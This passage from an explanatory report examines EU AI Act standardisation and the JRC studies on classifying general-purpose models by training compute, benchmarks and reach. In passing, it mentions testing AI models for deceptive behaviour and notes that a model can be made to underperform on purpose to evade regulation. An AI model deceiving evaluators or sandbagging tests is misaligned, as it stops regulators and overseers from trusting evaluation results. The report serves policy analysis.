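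The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The 2025 request, as adopted, expires on 28 February 2027, months before the first of those rules apply. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It had no plans at that stage to write "common specifications", the Act's substitute for missing or inadequate standards.

### Rights and the role of industry

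Gornet and Maxwell's more basic objection is that technical standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because a judge must decide from the circumstances whether someone's rights have been violated. Their main example is COMPAS, software used in the US to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. It was fair by one statistical measure and biased against African Americans by another, and many such measures cannot all be satisfied at once. Experts who choose one measure for a standard are therefore making a political choice, even if it looks technical.

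They accept that standards can define the available measures, explain how to run a risk assessment and give companies and regulators a common vocabulary. But they think standards should not set an acceptable level of unfairness or decide how much accuracy to give up for fairness. The draft standard on risk management is consistent with this view, since it requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the levels.

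This keeps a private committee from deciding how much discrimination is tolerable, but it leaves the first decision to the company selling the system. For many high-risk systems, that company also carries out the conformity assessment. More prescriptive standards would give companies less discretion and standards bodies more power over questions of rights. As a compromise, the JRC proposes that the standard prescribe how a company must choose, test and justify its thresholds. Regulators could then challenge the reasoning, though often only after the system was in use.

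Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, is more concerned with who writes the standards. In its July 2025 complaint to the Ombudsman, it argued that a few large companies dominate the drafting and that the public cannot see whom the experts represent. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the representation of societal interests.

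The Commission replied that writing technical specifications requires industry expertise and that companies are their main users. It also argued that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers from the committee. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management, and ETUC leads a group on inclusiveness. In a 2025 survey, civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

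That survey does not settle the campaigners' question, because an "independent" expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission has no official statistics on participation, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. Some JRC and DG CNECT staff can read the committee's working documents there, but the public cannot. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. The Commission argues that the ruling applies only once it has cited a standard in the Official Journal, by which time outsiders can no longer influence the drafting.

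The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards before approving them. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so. CEN and CENELEC are outside her authority because they are private associations.

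## What did the JRC's studies of general-purpose models propose, and what did the Commission adopt?

The AI Act only loosely defines general-purpose AI models and the subset that pose systemic risk. A general-purpose model must show "significant generality". A model usually counts as posing systemic risk because its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Before the duties began in August 2025, companies needed a practical way to tell which rules applied to them, and the JRC asked outside experts to help find one.

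### The pool of experts

In 2024 the JRC studied the problem internally, with help from two outsiders, José Hernández-Orallo and Jaime Sevilla, and concluded that the problem needed more research. From September 2024 to June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 external experts in close collaboration with the AI Office, according to the editors' note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025). The pool's main product was six external studies.

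Thirteen people wrote the six studies, so at least two members of the pool wrote none of them. The studies list their authors without naming employers. Several authors were academics, including Hernández-Orallo in Valencia, Dirk Hovy at Bocconi University in Milan and Joaquin Vanschoren in Eindhoven. Sevilla directs Epoch AI, the research group whose supercomputer figures appear in the JRC's Outlook Report. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

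The Commission set out its interpretation of the law on 18 July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In paragraph 11, the Commission acknowledges input from the JRC's pool. The studies were not public until October, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), so outsiders could not draw on them during the consultation in April and May.

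When it announced the studies, the Joint Research Centre said the pool's work had informed the guidelines. Neither it nor the Commission said which advice officials had used. The published studies may differ from the drafts that officials saw, since Erben and colleagues cite a web page they consulted in August, after the guidelines came out.

### Counting the calculations

Several of the rules depend on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Erben et al. and the European Commission describe the same two ways to estimate it.

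The first uses the model's design. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in the training data, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when it learns from the error. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data, this gives:

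6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The second method uses the hardware, multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they reach and the length of the training run. If 16,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and reach 40% of that, together they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁸ per second. They would need about 5.6 million seconds, or 65 days, to train the same model.

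These figures are close to those of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,384 chips. Erben and colleagues estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the short formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a more detailed one, a difference of about 6%. Both estimates exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk. They are well below the 10²⁶ FLOP that Erben and colleagues recommend.

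For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the short formula should count only the parameters used. If our model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the presumption would not apply.

The experts and the Commission disagree more about what to count and report:

| Item | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
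|---|---|---|
| Estimates required | Both methods, combined in a geometric mean | Either method, accurate to within 30% |
| Generating synthetic training data | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count it unless the data are public |
| Building a mixture of experts from existing models | Count only the largest model | Count all of them |
| Training a fixed teacher model | Leave out | Leave out |
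| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out |

The difference in the third row can change a model's legal status. If ten models of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP each were combined into one, the combined model would stay below the Act's threshold under the experts' method but exceed it under the Commission's. The Commission is stricter on this point, which makes it harder to hide compute by splitting up the training.

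The experts want companies to report figures from both methods, whereas the Commission lets companies choose one. In the experts' data, the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so a company could be just above the threshold by one and just below it by the other. The experts also want both figures because a large gap between them could reveal under-reporting, a check the Commission gave up by letting companies choose.

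### Where to set the threshold

Erben and colleagues want to raise the systemic-risk threshold tenfold because they think the current one covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the higher threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for regulators to examine thoroughly. Their forecasts of how many models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide for the AI Office to plan its staffing around.

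They also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year. These reviews matter more than the new number because the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, doubling about every six months. At that rate, the same problem would return about a year and a half after a tenfold increase in the threshold.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. A regulator who wants to catch every model above a fixed level of danger should therefore lower it, while one who wants to watch the most advanced models should raise it over time. Erben and colleagues accept that a threshold of 10²⁵ may be reasonable for some purposes.

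The Act's wording supports the first purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A fixed threshold fits that definition badly because, as the European Commission agrees, the standard will change as capabilities increase.

The Commission nevertheless kept 10²⁵ in its guidelines. It could not have changed the figure there, because the Act sets it and updating it requires a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or national governments can block. The guidelines do explain how a company can contest the classification. The provider of our 400-billion-parameter model could submit benchmark results to argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The provider has the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it cannot succeed by citing its safeguards.

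This procedure considers outdated models one at a time, whereas a higher threshold would exempt them all at once. It takes more work for providers and the Commission, but the Commission learns of every model above 10²⁵ FLOP before exempting any of them. With a higher threshold, the Commission could still designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, but it would first have to find out about the model.

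The proposal and the rules are most alike on when a company must notify the Commission. Erben and colleagues suggest that it do so when it commits its chips to the main training run. The Commission expects the company to estimate its training compute before that run starts, and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate passes the threshold. The Act's preamble had already pointed toward early notification, noting that companies plan their compute in advance.

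### Testing for generality

*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing what a model can do to decide whether it is general-purpose. It starts with 14 cognitive abilities from an earlier study of AI's effect on jobs, co-written by Emilia Gómez of the JRC, and keeps four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

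Their test, Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), uses more than 16,000 questions from existing benchmarks. A language model follows written criteria to rate how much of each ability every question demands. The model being tested then answers the questions, and its score in a domain is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. When measuring one ability, the researchers discard questions that demand more of another, so that a model does not fail a reasoning question because the text was hard to read. A regulator could average the domain scores or require a pass in, say, three of the four.

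This method has an advantage over ordinary benchmark averages, because a score measures how hard a task the model can manage, not just what share of a particular test it got right. Choosing a cut-off is harder. The researchers don't prescribe one, but they suggest that about 4 matches what experts would intuitively call general-purpose, and they name GPT-4o as an example. With a cut-off of 4, however, GPT-4o would fall short, since it averages 3.90 in their own results. Llama 3.1 405B would also fall short, at 3.73, even though its training compute puts it in the systemic-risk category, which the Act reserves for general-purpose models. A much smaller model with 14 billion parameters, which learned from DeepSeek's R1, would pass with 4.13.

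Lowering the cut-off to 3.5 would solve those cases. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 2.30, below every cut-off the researchers tried, and models of that generation prompted legislators to write these rules.

The European Commission considered it infeasible to list the capabilities and tasks that make a model general-purpose, so it uses two indicators. The model must have been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, and it must be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission derived the compute figure from the Act's preamble, which treats models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as general. It looked at eight models of roughly that size and chose a typical value.

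The Commission's own examples show that the threshold is a rough measure. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below it at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with 600 million passes it at 1.3 × 10²³ because its developer trained it on far more data. The Commission therefore allows exceptions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much compute went into it, and a model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks. In a footnote, the Commission leaves open the use of benchmarks in future.

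### Models that someone else has modified

Companies often train an existing model further, and it can be unclear when the result counts as a new model with a new provider. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how much the model's behaviour has changed by running the ADeLe test on both versions and adding up the differences in their scores. If the four scores went from 3, 3, 4 and 4 to 3, 4, 4 and 5, the total change would be 2, and regulators would decide whether that was enough to make it a new model. Regulators could instead compare the two versions' answers question by question, which is better at detecting narrow changes but depends heavily on the questions chosen.

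Testing every modified model would be laborious, so the researchers also consider proxies such as the money, compute or data used to modify it. They warn that the same amount of compute can have very different effects depending on the technique, and that removing a skill is much easier than adding one. They therefore want researchers to modify several models by varying amounts, measure how far each model's behaviour changes, and set a threshold only if the proxy predicts the change well enough.

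The European Commission adopted compute as a proxy for how much a modification changes a model. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly, but cites no experiments. It treats the original developer's own updates as part of the same model, so the threshold does not apply to them.

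For our 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the training compute is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 22 days on the same 16,000 chips. A company could therefore use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to modify the model without becoming its provider, although a new model trained with that much compute would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act.

Much smaller modifications can matter. Erben and colleagues note that DeepSeek spent about 20% of R1's compute budget on the later stage of training that improved its reasoning. That is a quarter of the compute used in the earlier stage, so an outside company doing the same work would have stayed under the one-third limit. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach the limit today and calls the limit "primarily forward-looking". It also describes the figure as indicative, which leaves the Commission some room to act on a smaller modification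 with large effects.

### Capabilities, safety tests and users

The other three studies look for signs of systemic risk besides compute. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests six benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and machine learning. Principal component analysis, a statistical technique, would combine what the results have in common into a single score, which regulators would compare with that of a reference model. The paper illustrates this with GPT-4o. A model that did badly on one benchmark could skip the rest.

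They recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference model every six months, and later developments support this. In February 2026, OpenAI said that one of the six benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, had lost its value, partly because models had seen some of the problems in training. The reference model, GPT-4o, is now far behind the most capable models.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes safety tests as a second trigger alongside capability. High capability scores alone do not make a model dangerous, and a less advanced model can still help someone plan a cyberattack. To limit costs, Vanschoren would reserve the most demanding tests for models that pass a capability threshold or are meant for high-risk fields. This is sensible, but it weakens the proposal for the models where he says it is most needed, since a less capable model with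 dangerous tendencies might never face those tests. He also acknowledges that safety benchmarks are less mature than capability benchmarks.

Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, focus on how many people use a model directly. A slight political or cultural bias may do little harm in one conversation, but could shift public opinion across millions. They consider such harm less severe than the catastrophes people fear from advanced models, but almost certain to be happening already. They propose that larger providers report monthly user numbers.

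The Act partly supports this idea. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission must consider this when deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk. But the Act also defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, whereas Röttger and colleagues are concerned with popular models even if they are not advanced. In the guidelines, the Commission set no threshold for benchmark scores, safety tests or users.

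### The case for cheap criteria

To judge both generality and modification, the experts proposed measuring what a model does, but the Commission chose to count the calculations used in training. It wanted criteria that are "simple to check" because many companies have to work out whether they are providers, including small ones that could not easily run thousands of test questions under controlled conditions.

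A company can also estimate compute before training, when there is no model to test. Compute is harder to manipulate than a benchmark result, because a developer can make a model underperform on purpose to avoid regulation but cannot easily cut compute without losing capability. The Commission also had a practical reason to use compute, since it needed figures by August 2025 and the studies of generality, modification and high-impact capabilities all left the final thresholds to policymakers.

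However, Erben and colleagues warn that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improve their answers by doing more calculations during use, which are not part of training compute. Developers can also add important skills late in training at relatively little cost. If they relied mainly on such techniques and reused the same base models, the experts say, compute thresholds would stop working as an early warning. The experts saw no sign of this in 2025 and still considered compute the best proxy available before a model's release.

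Regulators can have difficulty verifying a criterion even when companies can apply it easily. The AI Office depends largely on figures from the companies. Cloud providers could confirm how many chips a customer used and for how long, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, and the experts doubt that the Act gives regulators the power to demand such records.

These weaknesses matter least at the 10²³ threshold, where a mistake mostly means extra paperwork for a company and exceptions are available. They matter most for modified models, because below the one-third limit the Commission in effect relies on the original developer to foresee how other companies' changes might affect the risk. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can predict how much a given amount of further training will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will exist soon.
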